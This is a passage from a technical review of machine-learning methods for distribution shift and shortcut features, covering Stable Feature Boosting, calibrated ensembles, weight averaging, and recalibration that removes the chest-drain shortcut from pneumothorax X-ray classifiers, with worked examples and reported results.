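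For the target task, the program computes these features for every training image and uses them to cluster the images within each label. Group DRO then trains a classifier to do well on the worst cluster. On even digits, this method reached 69.1% accuracy, compared with 12.3% for ERM, and about matched group DRO with the true colours (68.7%). Over 12 pairs of tasks on digits, beer reviews, medical abstracts and birds, its average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 55.2% for ERM, 56.4% for the best ordinary transfer method and 79.6% with known shortcuts.

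A harder test on CelebA used eyeglasses as the source task and blond hair as the target, with younger and older people as environments. Average worst-group accuracy over 38 other attributes was 84.9%, compared with 66.8% for the best of 15 alternatives. The method cannot help if the two tasks share no shortcut.

Neither paper measured calibration. The ideal classifier in the Colored MNIST example is calibrated, but giving extra weight to mistakes may distort the predicted probabilities in practice, because some misclassified images are hard for other reasons. If the classifiers draw their answers at random, as in the proof, shape agrees with the label in only 58% of the mistakes that B's classifier makes on A. A final classifier that learned from many such images would be underconfident about shape.

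### Stable, unstable and complementary features

Ignoring colour also wastes information. In the Colored MNIST test environment, someone who knew that the correlation between colour and label had reversed could predict the label from colour with 90% accuracy, compared with 75% from shape alone. Stable Feature Boosting aims to recover this difference without test labels. It requires the stable feature X_S (shape) and the unstable feature X_U (colour) to meet three conditions.

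- X_S is stable, so P(Y | X_S) is the same in every environment. P(Y | X_U) may change.
- X_S is informative, meaning that it helps to predict the label in the test environment. It can be barely better than chance.
- X_S and X_U are complementary. Within an environment, once the label is known, one gives no further information about the other.

Colored MNIST meets all three conditions. The colour depends only on the final label, so among images with the same label, colour has the same distribution for every shape.

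During training, one network produces both sets of features. The loss has one term for predictions from the stable features and another for predictions from both sets together. The joint predictions use a separate classifier of the unstable features for each environment. An IRM penalty encourages stability, and another penalty discourages dependence between the two sets of features given the label. Temperature scaling then calibrates the stable predictor on labelled data from the training or validation environments.

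### Learning from noisy labels

In the test environment, the stable predictor assigns pseudolabels to the images. Training the combined predictor directly on them would not work, because the easiest way to match them is to reproduce the stable predictor's output and ignore colour. The method therefore trains a second predictor on the unstable features alone.

The pseudolabels are noisy, and the noise pulls the second predictor's probabilities towards the middle. Call the colour that goes with positive labels in training red. In the test environment, a red image has a 0.1 probability of being positive. For each image, the method uses the stable predictor's probability, which is equivalent to drawing a pseudolabel Ŷ at random. A positive shape gives Ŷ = 1 with probability 0.75, and a negative shape with probability 0.25. Let ε₁ be the probability that a truly positive image gets a positive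 pseudolabel, and ε₀ the same for negative images. Here

ε₁ = ε₀ = 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625.

The first term covers images whose shape matches the label, and the second covers those whose shape does not. Among red images, the share of positive pseudolabels is 0.1 × 0.625 + 0.9 × 0.375 = 0.40, so a predictor trained on the pseudolabels would give red images a probability of 0.40 instead of 0.1.

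This bias can be removed exactly:

1. Averaging over the true label gives P(Ŷ = 1 | X_U) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, X_U) P(Y = 1 | X_U) + P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, X_U) P(Y = 0 | X_U).
2. The pseudolabel depends only on X_S. By complementarity, its accuracy for each class is therefore the same for every colour, and the two pseudolabel probabilities on the right are ε₁ and 1 − ε₀.
3. Solving for the unknown gives

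P(Y = 1 | X_U) = (P(Ŷ = 1 | X_U) + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1).

For red images this is (0.40 + 0.625 − 1) / 0.25 = 0.1, the correct value. The denominator is positive whenever X_S is informative, but a small one magnifies sampling errors. Dividing by 0.25 turns an error of one percentage point in the 0.40 into an error of four points in the result.

Computing the accuracies ε₀ and ε₁ also requires no test labels if the stable predictor is calibrated. If p is its predicted probability that an image has label 1, ε₁ is the average of p² divided by the average of p. In the example, that is (0.75² + 0.25²) / (0.75 + 0.25) = 0.625.

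### What colour adds

The last step combines the two predictors. With logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), complementarity gives

logit P(Y = 1 | X_S, X_U) = logit P(Y = 1 | X_S) + logit P(Y = 1 | X_U) − logit P(Y = 1).

Clark and colleagues used this rule for debiasing. They divided out what the shortcut indicates about the label in training, while Stable Feature Boosting multiplies in what it indicates at test time. Stable Feature Boosting uses the average of the stable predictor's probabilities as the prevalence P(Y = 1).

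Suppose an image has a positive shape and is green, and green alone gives a 0.9 probability of a positive label at test time. The odds of a positive label are 3 from shape and 9 from colour, so the combined odds are 3 × 9 = 27, a probability of 27/28, or 0.964. If the shape is positive but the image is red, the odds are 3/9, so the negative label has a probability of 0.75. The two cues point to the same label in 70% of the test images. The table compares this ideal predictor with versions that leave out a step.

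| Predictor | Confidence when the cues agree | Confidence when they disagree | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.750 | 0.750 (follows shape) | 75% | 0 |
| Colour added, no bias correction | 0.818 | 0.667 (follows shape) | 75% | 0.23 |
| Colour added, overconfident shape predictor | 0.964 | 0.750 (follows shape) | 75% | 0.15 |
| Colour added, both steps correct | 0.964 | 0.750 (follows colour) | 90% | 0 |

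Once its relationship to the label at test time is known, colour adds 15 points of accuracy without harming calibration. The middle rows show two faulty versions that are worse than leaving colour out. Without bias correction, the predictor gives colour too little weight, so adding colour never changes an answer but makes the probabilities wrong. In the second version, the shape predictor gives 0.9 where it should give 0.75. The method then overestimates the accuracy of the pseudolabels and corrects them too little, so it gives red images a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.1. The stable predictor must therefore be calibrated even if only accuracy matters.

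*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* proves that, under the three conditions, the combined predictor approaches the best possible one for the test environment as the number of unlabelled images grows. The theorem also applies to features that were absent from the training data. For example, a stable predictor of diabetes based on age and genetics could help a clinic use new glucose readings.

A change in prevalence can break the first condition, and then both the pseudolabels and their estimated accuracies are wrong. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) allows for one kind of difference between environments, a constant added to all of an environment's scores, and estimates how widely these constants vary.

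### Results on digits, drawings and tumours

The researchers' simplest test used two binary features, both noisy copies of the label. The stable feature matched the label 75% of the time. The unstable feature matched it 95% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other, but only 10% in the test data. On the test data, ERM was 9.9% accurate, IRM 74.9% and Stable Feature Boosting 89.2%, close to the maximum of 90%.

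On Colored MNIST, the method's stable predictor was 70.6% accurate, and adapting it to the test images raised this to 88.1%. A network trained on labelled test data reached 89.9%. The researchers did use some labels from the test environment to choose the best settings, as is common on this dataset.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Stable predictor only | 70.6 |
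| Adapted, without bias correction or calibration | 78.0 |
| Adapted, stable predictor calibrated | 80.6 |
| Adapted, bias correction | 83.4 |
| Adapted, both | 84.9 |
| Adapted, both, five rounds | 88.7 |
| Adapted with true test labels | 89.0 |

The order of the versions fits the theory, but the evidence for each part is weak. The researchers ran each version only three times, and the standard errors of the four one-round versions are about three points, as large as some of the differences between versions. Also calibrating the unstable predictor to the pseudolabels did not help (84.4%).

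When the method runs for several rounds, each round's combined predictor supplies the pseudolabels for the next. This raised accuracy, but the theorem no longer applies because the new pseudolabels depend on colour. In the idealised problem, a second correction lowers the probability for red images from 0.1 to below zero, and the method replaces it with zero. The predictor then uses colour to make predictions with 100% confidence but is still right 90% of the time, so its ECE rises from 0 to 0.10. The reported accuracy of 88.1% comes from three rounds, and the researchers did not measure calibration for that predictor.

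Further tests varied how often colour agreed with the label. The table compares the method with ERM, IRM and an IRM network retrained on its own pseudolabels without correction. The last column shows the best accuracy possible from the two cues. All figures are percentages.

| Colour agrees with label | ERM | IRM | IRM, retrained | Stable Feature Boosting | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
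| 90 | 88.5 | 70.3 | 89.4 | 90.5 | 90 |
| 70 | 70.6 | 70.2 | 68.7 | 71.0 | 75 |
| 50 | 52.5 | 69.9 | 63.5 | 69.2 | 75 |
| 30 | 34.7 | 69.7 | 67.5 | 71.2 | 75 |
| 10 | 16.4 | 69.6 | 87.2 | 88.7 | 90 |

Simple retraining does almost as well as Stable Feature Boosting when colour is a strong cue in either direction. The gap is wider when colour is uninformative, where retraining lowers the IRM network's score by about six points and Stable Feature Boosting loses almost nothing.

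Other methods can replace IRM for learning the stable predictor. Two alternatives gave almost the same accuracy after adaptation (88.2% and 88.7%), but CLOvE gave only 77.0%, with a standard error of 6.6. This is surprising because CLOvE is a penalty designed to produce calibrated predictors, although its stable predictor was also the least accurate (67.0%).

The gains on real images were smaller. On PACS, with each visual style held out in turn, adaptation raised the stable predictor's accuracy by 2.1 to 2.9 points. Accuracy on sketches, the hardest style, was 71.8%, compared with 65.4% for ERM.

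On Camelyon17's unseen hospital, the method scored 90.3%, about the same as ERM and IRM, which each scored 90.2%. The researchers found that a lower learning rate and earlier stopping had raised the ERM and IRM scores from about 70%. Wald and colleagues' networks reached only 74% to 80% at this hospital with CLOvE. They were trained on different data, but careful tuning of ordinary training may matter more on this dataset than any of the invariance methods.

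All of these results are accuracies. The researchers used the ECE to choose a temperature in the training or validation environments, but did not report it for the test environments.

### When the features are not complementary

Complementarity is the hardest condition to check, because it concerns the true labels of the test data. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* shows with an example why the theorem requires it. Let X_S and X_U be independent coin flips. In one world, the label is positive when both coins show heads. In another, it is positive when X_S shows heads and X_U shows tails. The unlabelled data and the relation between X_S and the label are the same in both worlds, so no method could tell from them whether heads on X_U is evidence for or against a positive label.

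The researchers also tested the method on synthetic data that violate the condition. A stable bit predicts the label 75% of the time, and the unstable bit depends on both the label and the stable bit. Stable Feature Boosting still reached 88.6% test accuracy, up from 74.9% before adaptation. The rival method ACTIR, which assumes that both features are effects of the label, scored 43.5%. The researchers suggest that the test environment may violate the condition only weakly, or that a weaker condition is enough.

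The equations that generate the data suggest a simpler explanation. The unstable bit alone is independent of the label, so a predictor that used only this bit could not improve on 75%. But a feature that records whether the two bits differ is a noisy copy of the label, and its noise is unrelated to the stable bit, which makes the feature complementary to that bit. The network receives both bits and can construct this feature, so the good result does not show that the method works without complementary features.

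The method can fail if Colored MNIST is changed slightly so that colour copies shape in the test environment: every positive shape is green and every negative shape is red. Colour then adds no information, and the best predictor still gives the more likely label a probability of 0.75. Among green images, 75% of the pseudolabels are positive, and the correction turns this into (0.75 + 0.625 − 1) / 0.25 = 1.5, which the method cuts to 1. The combined predictor then gives every answer a probability of 1 but is wrong on a quarter of them. Adaptation leaves accuracy unchanged and raises the ECE from 0 to 0.25.

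Calibration also suffers when colour only partly copies shape. If colour matches shape in 60% of images and is otherwise unrelated to the label, the correction raises the probability for green images from the true value of 0.55 to 0.70. The combined predictor then gives the label indicated by shape a probability of 0.875 when the cues agree and 0.563 when they disagree. Shape is right 75% of the time in both cases, so the ECE is 0.15.

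Hospital data could easily contain such overlaps. For example, severe pneumonia might be easier to see on an X-ray and also make staff more likely to use a portable scanner at the bedside. Among patients with pneumonia, the type of scanner would then be related to how clearly the disease shows, and the method would count some of the same evidence twice.

The researchers argue that bias correction should usually help even when the features are not complementary. Their argument concerns how often the unstable predictor's probability falls on the correct side of 0.5, and so how often its answer is right. In the copying example, the corrected predictor's probabilities are on the correct side for every image but are still badly wrong.

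## Averaging a standard and a robust model after calibration

Stable Feature Boosting needs unlabelled test data to use a shortcut again. Without such data, an engineer often has to choose between two models. A standard model, trained by ERM, is usually more accurate on in-distribution (ID) data, while a robust model, trained to rely less on shortcuts, is usually more accurate on shifted data. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) proposed using both models by calibrating each one on ID data and then averaging their probabilities.

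### Why calibration comes first

The procedure has three steps and uses no OOD data.

1. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out ID data.
2. For each model, find the temperature at which its average confidence on those data equals its accuracy.
3. For a new input, average the two models' probabilities for each class and choose the class with the highest average.

Suppose two models classify photographs as cows or camels. The table shows the predicted probability of "cow" for two photographs of cows. The overconfident standard model is the calibrated standard model with its logits multiplied by five, so both predict the same animal for each photograph.

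| Photograph | Robust model | Standard model, calibrated | Average | Standard model, overconfident | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on a beach | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Cow half hidden by grass | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

When both models are calibrated, the more confident one determines the average's answer in each case, and both answers are right. An overconfident standard model determines the answer in both cases, so the average is wrong on the beach photograph. If that model's logits were even larger, the average would nearly always match its answer, whatever the robust model predicted.

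### Eleven natural shifts

Kumar and colleagues took most of their models from earlier studies, which had used four methods to make models robust. On four datasets, the robust model was a pretrained network with only its last layer retrained, while the standard model had every layer retrained. For ImageNet, the robust model was CLIP, a network that matches images with text, without further training, and the standard model was a fine-tuned version of it. On three datasets, only the standard model received extra information, such as the local climate. For camera-trap photographs, the robust model was trained with CORAL, a penalty on differences between environments, which Wald and colleagues also tested.

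The table gives OOD accuracy in per cent for a plain average of the two models' probabilities and for the calibrated average.

| Shift | Robust model | Plain average | Calibrated average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity30, new subtypes | Last layer only | 64.6 | 64.7 |
| Living17, new subtypes | Last layer only | 81.8 | 82.2 |
| CIFAR-10 to STL, a similar collection | Last layer only | 87.2 | 87.3 |
| DomainNet, sketches to photographs | Last layer only | 78.7 | 86.1 |
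| ImageNet to a recreated test set | CLIP | 73.4 | 73.2 |
| ImageNet to artistic renditions | CLIP | 77.5 | 77.9 |
| ImageNet to sketches | CLIP | 52.0 | 52.3 |
| Land cover, rest of the world to Africa | No climate data | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Cropland, new American states | No location data | 90.9 | 91.3 |
| CelebA, bare heads to hats | No attribute tags | 76.9 | 77.6 |
| Camera traps, new locations | CORAL | 65.3 | 66.3 |

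The next table shows the average results. The eleven shifts involve only nine ID test sets because three of the shifts start from ImageNet. The figures for the plain and tuned averages are means of the paper's results for individual datasets.

| Model | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7 | 65.2 |
| Robust | 86.8 | 72.3 |
| Plain average | 89.9 | 73.4 |
| Average with weights tuned for ID accuracy | 90.3 | 71.5 |
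| Calibrated average | 90.3 | 74.5 |

The calibrated average matched or beat both of its members on ten of the eleven shifts, but most of the benefit came from averaging. Calibration raised the plain average's OOD accuracy by a mean of only 1.1 points across the shifts, and DomainNet accounted for well over half of that. On the other ten shifts, the mean gain was less than half a point. The large gain on DomainNet fits the cow example, because the standard model's OOD ECE there was 29.5% before calibration, compared with 1.8% for the robust model.

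Tuning the weights for ID accuracy lowers accuracy on shifted data because it can favour the model that relies on shortcuts, which work on ID data. On artistic renditions, the tuned average was 64.0% accurate, almost 14 points below the calibrated average.

Some of the OOD gain over a single robust model would come from averaging any two models. On six datasets, Kumar and colleagues also calibrated and averaged two robust models, which gave 76.2% OOD accuracy, compared with 76.5% for the mixed pair of one standard and one robust model. The mixed pair had a clearer advantage on ID data, with 91.8% accuracy against 89.7%.

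The calibrated average performed similarly OOD to self-training, in which a new model is trained on an earlier model's labels for unlabelled data. On the three datasets where Kumar and colleagues compared the two, self-training was slightly ahead OOD on land cover (61.0% against 60.8%) and CelebA (78.7% against 77.6%), and behind on cropland (90.6% against 91.3%). These gaps are about the size of the standard errors. The calibrated average was ahead on ID data in all three cases and needed no unlabelled data, but it requires running two models for every prediction. These results support a weaker claim than the one in the paper's abstract, which states that the method outperforms self-training.

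### How well calibrated the models were after the shift

Calibrating the models on ID data did not keep them calibrated on OOD data. On the eleven shifts, the calibrated standard model had an average ECE of 9.5% and the robust model 7.1%. Over all 14 of the paper's OOD test sets, including three with reversed shortcuts, the averages were 11.3% and 6.8%. On DomainNet, calibration raised the robust model's OOD ECE from 1.8% to 5.5%. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) also found that recalibration on ID data can worsen a model's calibration under severe shift.

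The average can still be accurate because its prediction depends mainly on the models' relative confidence. If both models' log-odds are twice as large as they should be, halving them changes neither which model is more confident nor the sign of their sum. Calibration on ID data made the models' OOD calibration errors more similar. Before it, their average OOD ECEs were 15.3% and 7.2%.

Relative confidence can also be wrong. On the African land-cover data, the standard model was six points more confident than the robust one but almost five points less accurate. The calibrated average still scored 60.8%, compared with 60.4% for the robust model alone. A model with higher average confidence can still be unsure about the images it gets wrong, where the other model's prediction should determine the average's answer.

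Kumar and colleagues report the ECE of the two models but not of their average. We can still use their other figures to limit how overconfident the averaged model could be, because its mean confidence can't exceed the mean of the two models' confidences. Across the eleven shifts, that mean is 76.2%, and the averaged model was 74.5% accurate, so overall it was overconfident by at most 1.7 points. The standard model was overconfident by 8.9 points and the robust model by 6.0.

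This is encouraging, but the errors differ in direction between datasets. By the same calculation, the average was at least 12 points underconfident on artistic renditions and may have been as much as 12 points overconfident on Entity30. On ID data it was underconfident by at least 2.7 points overall. Anyone using its probabilities as well as its answers would have to recalibrate it, but Roschewitz and colleagues found that a temperature fitted after averaging can remove the underconfidence that helps under shift.

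### When the combination is the best possible

Kumar and colleagues analysed a simplified version that adds the two models' logits instead of averaging their probabilities. They assume that classes are equally common and that the two models' outputs are independent given the label. If both models are also calibrated, the rule that Clark and colleagues used for debiasing applies. With two classes, log-odds of s from the standard model and r from the robust model combine to give s + r. No other way of combining the two outputs has a lower error rate, so on ID data the sum is at least as accurate as either model. The proof covers only adding logits, but in the experiments averaging probabilities was slightly more accurate under natural shifts (74.5% against 74.1%).

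For OOD data, the analysis considers three cases.

- **Suppressed features.** The correct log-odds are τs and τr, with the same positive τ for both models. The sum keeps its sign, so it is still the best combination.
- **Missing features.** The standard model finds nothing it recognises and s is 0, so the sum follows the robust model.
- **Reversed features.** The correct log-odds from the standard model are −βs, with β positive. The sum is then at best as accurate as the robust model and at worst as inaccurate as the standard one.

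The last result holds because the sum overrules the robust model only when s points strongly the other way. After a reversal, such an s is evidence for the robust model's answer, so overruling that answer makes an error more likely. The guarantees for the first two cases also require prevalence to stay the same, but in hospitals it often doesn't.

### A reversed shortcut

How well averaging works depends on the kind of failure, as Colored MNIST shows. Suppose the standard model uses only colour, with a confidence of 0.85, and the robust model uses only shape, with a confidence of 0.75. Both are calibrated on the pooled training data. When they disagree, the average probability for the colour model's label is (0.85 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.55, so the averaged prediction always follows colour.

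| Colour in the new data | Accuracy, colour model | Accuracy, shape model | Accuracy, average | ECE, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 85% | 75% | 85% | 0.13 |
| Removed (grey digits) | 50% | 75% | 75% | 0.13 |
| Random | 50% | 75% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Reversed | 10% | 75% | 10% | 0.53 |

The average matches the better model in the first two rows and the worse one in the last two. The third row falls outside all three of the paper's cases. Random colour does not reverse the shortcut, but the colour model stays as confident as before. So even without a reversal, the method is safe only if the standard model loses confidence when its shortcut stops working.

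Kumar and colleagues used three datasets with reversed shortcuts and trained the robust models with group DRO. In the Waterbirds training data, the background (water or land) usually matches the type of bird. In MNLI, negation words go with contradiction, and in CivilComments, mentions of a Christian identity go with non-toxic comments. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Standard | Robust | Plain average | Calibrated average |
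|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 65.5 | 77.4 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
| Waterbirds | 60.4 | 88.1 | 66.9 | 81.1 |
| CivilComments | 56.8 | 84.2 | 76.0 | 71.8 |

The calibrated average fell between its members each time, as the analysis predicts. On CivilComments, calibration made the average worse.

Averaging two models reduces the harm from a broken shortcut if the models rely on different shortcuts. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, give the example of classifying a brown dog on grass after training on data in which cows stood on grass and camels had brown fur. One model uses the background and scores dog, cow and camel at 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The other uses the fur and scores them at 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both models misclassify the dog, but averaging their scores gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which makes dog the top prediction.

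A test of the idea used digits accompanied by 32 coloured patches, each a separate shortcut. When each patch had an 80% chance of being replaced at random, a single network was 49% accurate. Averaging two networks raised accuracy to 56%, and averaging sixteen raised it to 65%. With only one patch, averaging left accuracy at about 28%.

### Averaging weights instead of predictions

Weight averaging avoids the cost of running two networks. It combines the parameters θ of one network before and after fine-tuning:

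θ = (1 − λ) θ_before + λ θ_after.

Weight averaging requires both models to have the same architecture. WiSE-FT, a widely used version, averages the weights of CLIP with those of a copy fine-tuned on an image dataset. In the ImageNet results that Lin and colleagues list, average accuracy over five shifted test sets was 58.1% for CLIP, 53.8% for the fine-tuned copy and 63.0% for the weight-averaged model. On ImageNet itself, the weight-averaged model was also slightly more accurate than the fine-tuned copy (81.7% against 81.3%).

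The fine-tuned copy's overconfidence is a problem here too. On a set of difficult photographs, it was 37% accurate with an average confidence above 70%. Fitting a temperature on ImageNet, as in Kumar and colleagues' method, still left its confidence above 60%. A temperature also rescales only the last layer, while weight averaging mixes all layers. Rescaling the last layer before averaging left OOD accuracy at 63.0%.

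Lin and colleagues instead used label smoothing and mixup to discourage overconfidence during fine-tuning, then averaged the weights, which raised OOD accuracy to 64.9%. Better calibration probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the fine-tuned copy also became more accurate on its own (56.6%). Reducing the original fine-tuned copy's share of the average in every layer gave 64.1%, but they chose that share separately for each shifted test set.

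*Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) modified the fine-tuned copy before averaging and got a better trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy on all the shifts tested. But these accuracy gains are weak evidence of better calibration. Averaging weights can raise mean confidence, which averaging probabilities cannot do. *DaWin* (2024) found that a weight average's predictions usually had lower entropy than those of either original model, meaning they were more concentrated on a few classes.

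In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) averaged pretrained language models with versions trained to follow instructions, and measured both accuracy and calibration. Their averaging follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line. The table gives results for Gemma-3-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, on MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple-choice questions) and IFEval (a test of following instructions).

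| λ, share of the instruction-trained model | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 0.024 | 19.4 |
| 0.4 | 44.3 | 0.219 | 40.7 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.265 | 47.5 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 76.2 |
| 1 | 39.8 | 0.533 | 77.1 |

An even mixture answered more questions correctly than either original model and had half the ECE of the instruction-trained model, though still eleven times that of the pretrained model. It also lost much of the ability to follow instructions. Even at λ = 0.9, the score on a test of avoiding toxic language fell from 86.4 to 58.2. The benchmarks have no designed shift from ID to OOD data, so the results are about overconfidence caused by further training and do not show what happens when a shortcut fails.

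*Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) measured calibration under shift. Its method uses the original CLIP as a reference to correct the fine-tuned model's confidence, without changing the fine-tuned weights. For all five fine-tuning methods tested, this reduced the average ECE over 11 datasets on classes absent from fine-tuning. The same fixed rule also worked when the visual style changed, without calibration data from the new domain.

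## Chest drains and pneumothorax: shortcut removal by recalibration

In an averaged ensemble, calibration determines how much each model influences the result. When an engineer knows which patients show a shortcut, calibration can also cancel the shortcut within a single model. Two researchers proposed this in September 2026 for a well-known shortcut in chest X-rays, the tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung.

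### A treatment that gives away the diagnosis

In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air has leaked between the lung and the chest wall. A tube called a chest drain lets the air out. Hospitals keep taking X-rays after inserting the drain, so many images labelled "pneumothorax" show a patient who already has one. A network can score well on these images by detecting the drain.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found the problem when a radiologist reviewed a network's mistakes and saw that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set, and 80% of the pneumothorax cases had one. The network's AUC (also written AUROC) was 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without, a difference that was not visible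 in the overall figure of 0.87. The cases without drains matter most because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless.

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) also reports a higher AUC with drains (0.85) than without (0.77) on CheXpert, a large public collection. The shortcut can also look like sex bias. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), a classifier's performance differed significantly between men and women, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers gave both sexes the same share of drains in the test set.

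### Why ordinary training keeps the shortcut

The September 2026 proposal starts from the claim that ERM calibrates each group of patients to that group's own prevalence in the training data. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) had proved a general version in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*. A model's average calibration error in a group is at most 2√(excess / share). The excess is the model's squared error minus that of the best possible predictor that sees both the input and the group, and the share is the group's fraction of the population. For a group that makes up half the patients, an excess of 0.0001 limits the error to 0.028, but an excess of 0.01 limits it only to 0.28. The excess can be small only if the input reveals the group or the group is irrelevant to the prediction. A drain is plainly visible on an X-ray, so a good network can come close to that best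 predictor.

A small example shows the effect on individual patients. Half of all patients have a drain, and the prevalence of pneumothorax is 0.75 among them and 0.25 among the rest. The only other cue is a faint line at the lung's edge, which appears in 70% of patients with a pneumothorax and 30% of those without, whether or not they have a drain. By Bayes' rule, the line's presence multiplies the odds of pneumothorax by 0.7/0.3, and its absence divides them by the same number. The second column of the table gives the resulting probabilities, which are also the true frequencies in the training population.

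| Patient | Probability after ERM | Adjusted to a prevalence of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Drain, line visible | 0.875 | 0.70 |
| Drain, no line | 0.563 | 0.30 |
| No drain, line visible | 0.438 | 0.70 |
| No drain, no line | 0.125 | 0.30 |

The ERM model is perfectly calibrated in both groups, yet it ranks every patient with a drain above every patient without one. If an engineer treated the two groups as environments, the model would pass the invariance test, because the groups have no scores in common. Calibration within groups therefore does not remove this shortcut. The researchers describe such a model as overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other, which is true when it is judged against a population where drains are unrelated to the disease.

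### Adjusting both groups to one prevalence

In that reference population, both groups have the same prevalence π*. If π_g is the prevalence of group g in training, a calibrated probability p becomes

p* = p(π*/π_g) / [p(π*/π_g) + (1 − p)(1 − π*)/(1 − π_g)].

In log-odds, this is a constant shift for each group:

logit p* = logit p + logit π* − logit π_g.

With π* = 0.5, a score of 0.75 for a patient with a drain and a score of 0.25 for a patient without one both become 0.5, because neither X-ray contained any evidence beyond the presence or absence of the drain. In the table, the adjusted scores depend only on the line. The formula assumes that the scores are already calibrated in each group, so a real network first needs ordinary recalibration in each group.

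Every patient in a group receives the same shift, so the order within each group stays the same, but the order between groups can change. A patient with a drain and no line starts at 0.563, above a patient with a line and no drain at 0.438. After the adjustment, the first is at 0.30 and the second at 0.70. A single temperature or isotonic curve for all patients could not reverse their order.

Clark and colleagues used the same arithmetic to divide out a bias-only model. Here the bias-only model is a table with two entries, 0.75 for a drain and 0.25 for no drain.

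### Matching scores within each class

The researchers' other method changes the training. It adds a penalty that compares average scores between groups separately for each class:

- the average score of sick patients with a drain against that of sick patients without one, and
- the average score of healthy patients with a drain against that of healthy patients without one.

In the example, the ERM model gives sick patients an average score of 0.78 with a drain and 0.34 without. Healthy patients average 0.66 and 0.22, so the gap is 0.44 in both classes. After the adjustment to a prevalence of 0.5, sick patients average 0.58 and healthy patients 0.42, with or without a drain, and the penalty is zero. Comparing the drain groups without separating sick from healthy patients would be a mistake, because patients with drains are sick more often and even a model that ignored drains would give them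 higher scores on average.

The penalty requires similar scores given the label, whereas calibration by group requires the same label frequency given the score. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a model can meet both requirements only if prevalence is equal in the two groups or prediction is perfect. The reason takes two lines. Let μ₁ be the average score of sick patients and μ₀ that of healthy ones. In a calibrated group the average score equals the prevalence π, so

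π = πμ₁ + (1 − π)μ₀, which gives π/(1 − π) = μ₀/(1 − μ₁).

If two groups have the same μ₁ and μ₀, the right-hand side is the same for both, so they have the same prevalence. The only exception is μ₁ = 1 and μ₀ = 0, where the fraction is undefined and the model is always right.

Among patients with an adjusted score of 0.70 in the example, 87.5% of those with a drain have a pneumothorax, but only 44% of those without. Over all patients with this score the share is exactly 70%, so a reliability diagram on pooled data would look perfect. In a hospital that resembles the training data, a doctor who reads 0.70 as a patient's risk would underestimate it for patients with a drain and overestimate it for those without. The score is a correct probability only where half the patients in each group have a pneumothorax.

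The choice of condition depends on what the engineer expects to change. If the relation between drains and the disease will stay the same, calibration by group gives better predictions. If it may weaken or reverse, the adjusted score is safer because it doesn't use that relation. In a hospital where the engineer knows the new prevalence in each group, the same formula can produce calibrated probabilities for both. Calibrating chosen groups separately can therefore handle the change in prevalence that made multicalibration fail.

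### The mirror image of IRM

Invariant learning has its own version of the first condition. IRM requires the average label for a given score to be equal in every environment. In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, Huh and Baidya (2022) instead required the average score for a given label to be equal in every environment, a principle they called MRI, for "mirror-reflected IRM".

Huh and Baidya argue for MRI on the grounds that its simplified form can still exclude shortcuts when IRM's does not. The two-bit counterexample of Kamath and colleagues showed that predictors that use the shortcut can satisfy IRMv1, the simplified form of IRM. The simplified MRI condition requires the average product of score and label to be the same in every environment, with labels of −1 and +1. For a linear model this is a linear equation in the weights. Huh and Baidya proved that this condition removes all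 d shortcut features from a linear predictor when there are more than d training environments in general position. In an example with one stable feature, one shortcut and two environments, IRMv1 had four local solutions, two of which used the shortcut, while MRI had only the correct solution.

They also tested a variant of Colored MNIST in which shape agrees with the label 90% of the time. Colour agrees with it 100% of the time in one training set and 80% in the other, but only 10% at test. With the better of two optimisation methods, IRMv1 and MRI had similar test accuracy (91% and 90%), but MRI's probabilities were much better. Its test loss was 0.29, compared with 0.47 for IRMv1 and 0.24 for a network trained on data where colour was uninformative. Neither method significantly improved on ERM on two collections of ordinary photographs.

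MRI assumes that the label has the same distribution in every environment, which is false when the groups are patients with and without drains. The average of score times label mixes the two classes in proportion to prevalence, so it can differ between groups even for a model that ignores drains. The score-matching penalty avoids this problem by comparing each class separately.

### Results on two X-ray collections

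The September 2026 experiments used CheXpert and a second collection, SIIM-ACR. The researchers fine-tuned a DenseNet on both, and also trained classifiers on top of two frozen medical foundation models, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight. They divided the test cases into aligned cases, where the shortcut gives the right answer (a pneumothorax with a drain, or neither), and misaligned cases, where it gives the wrong one.

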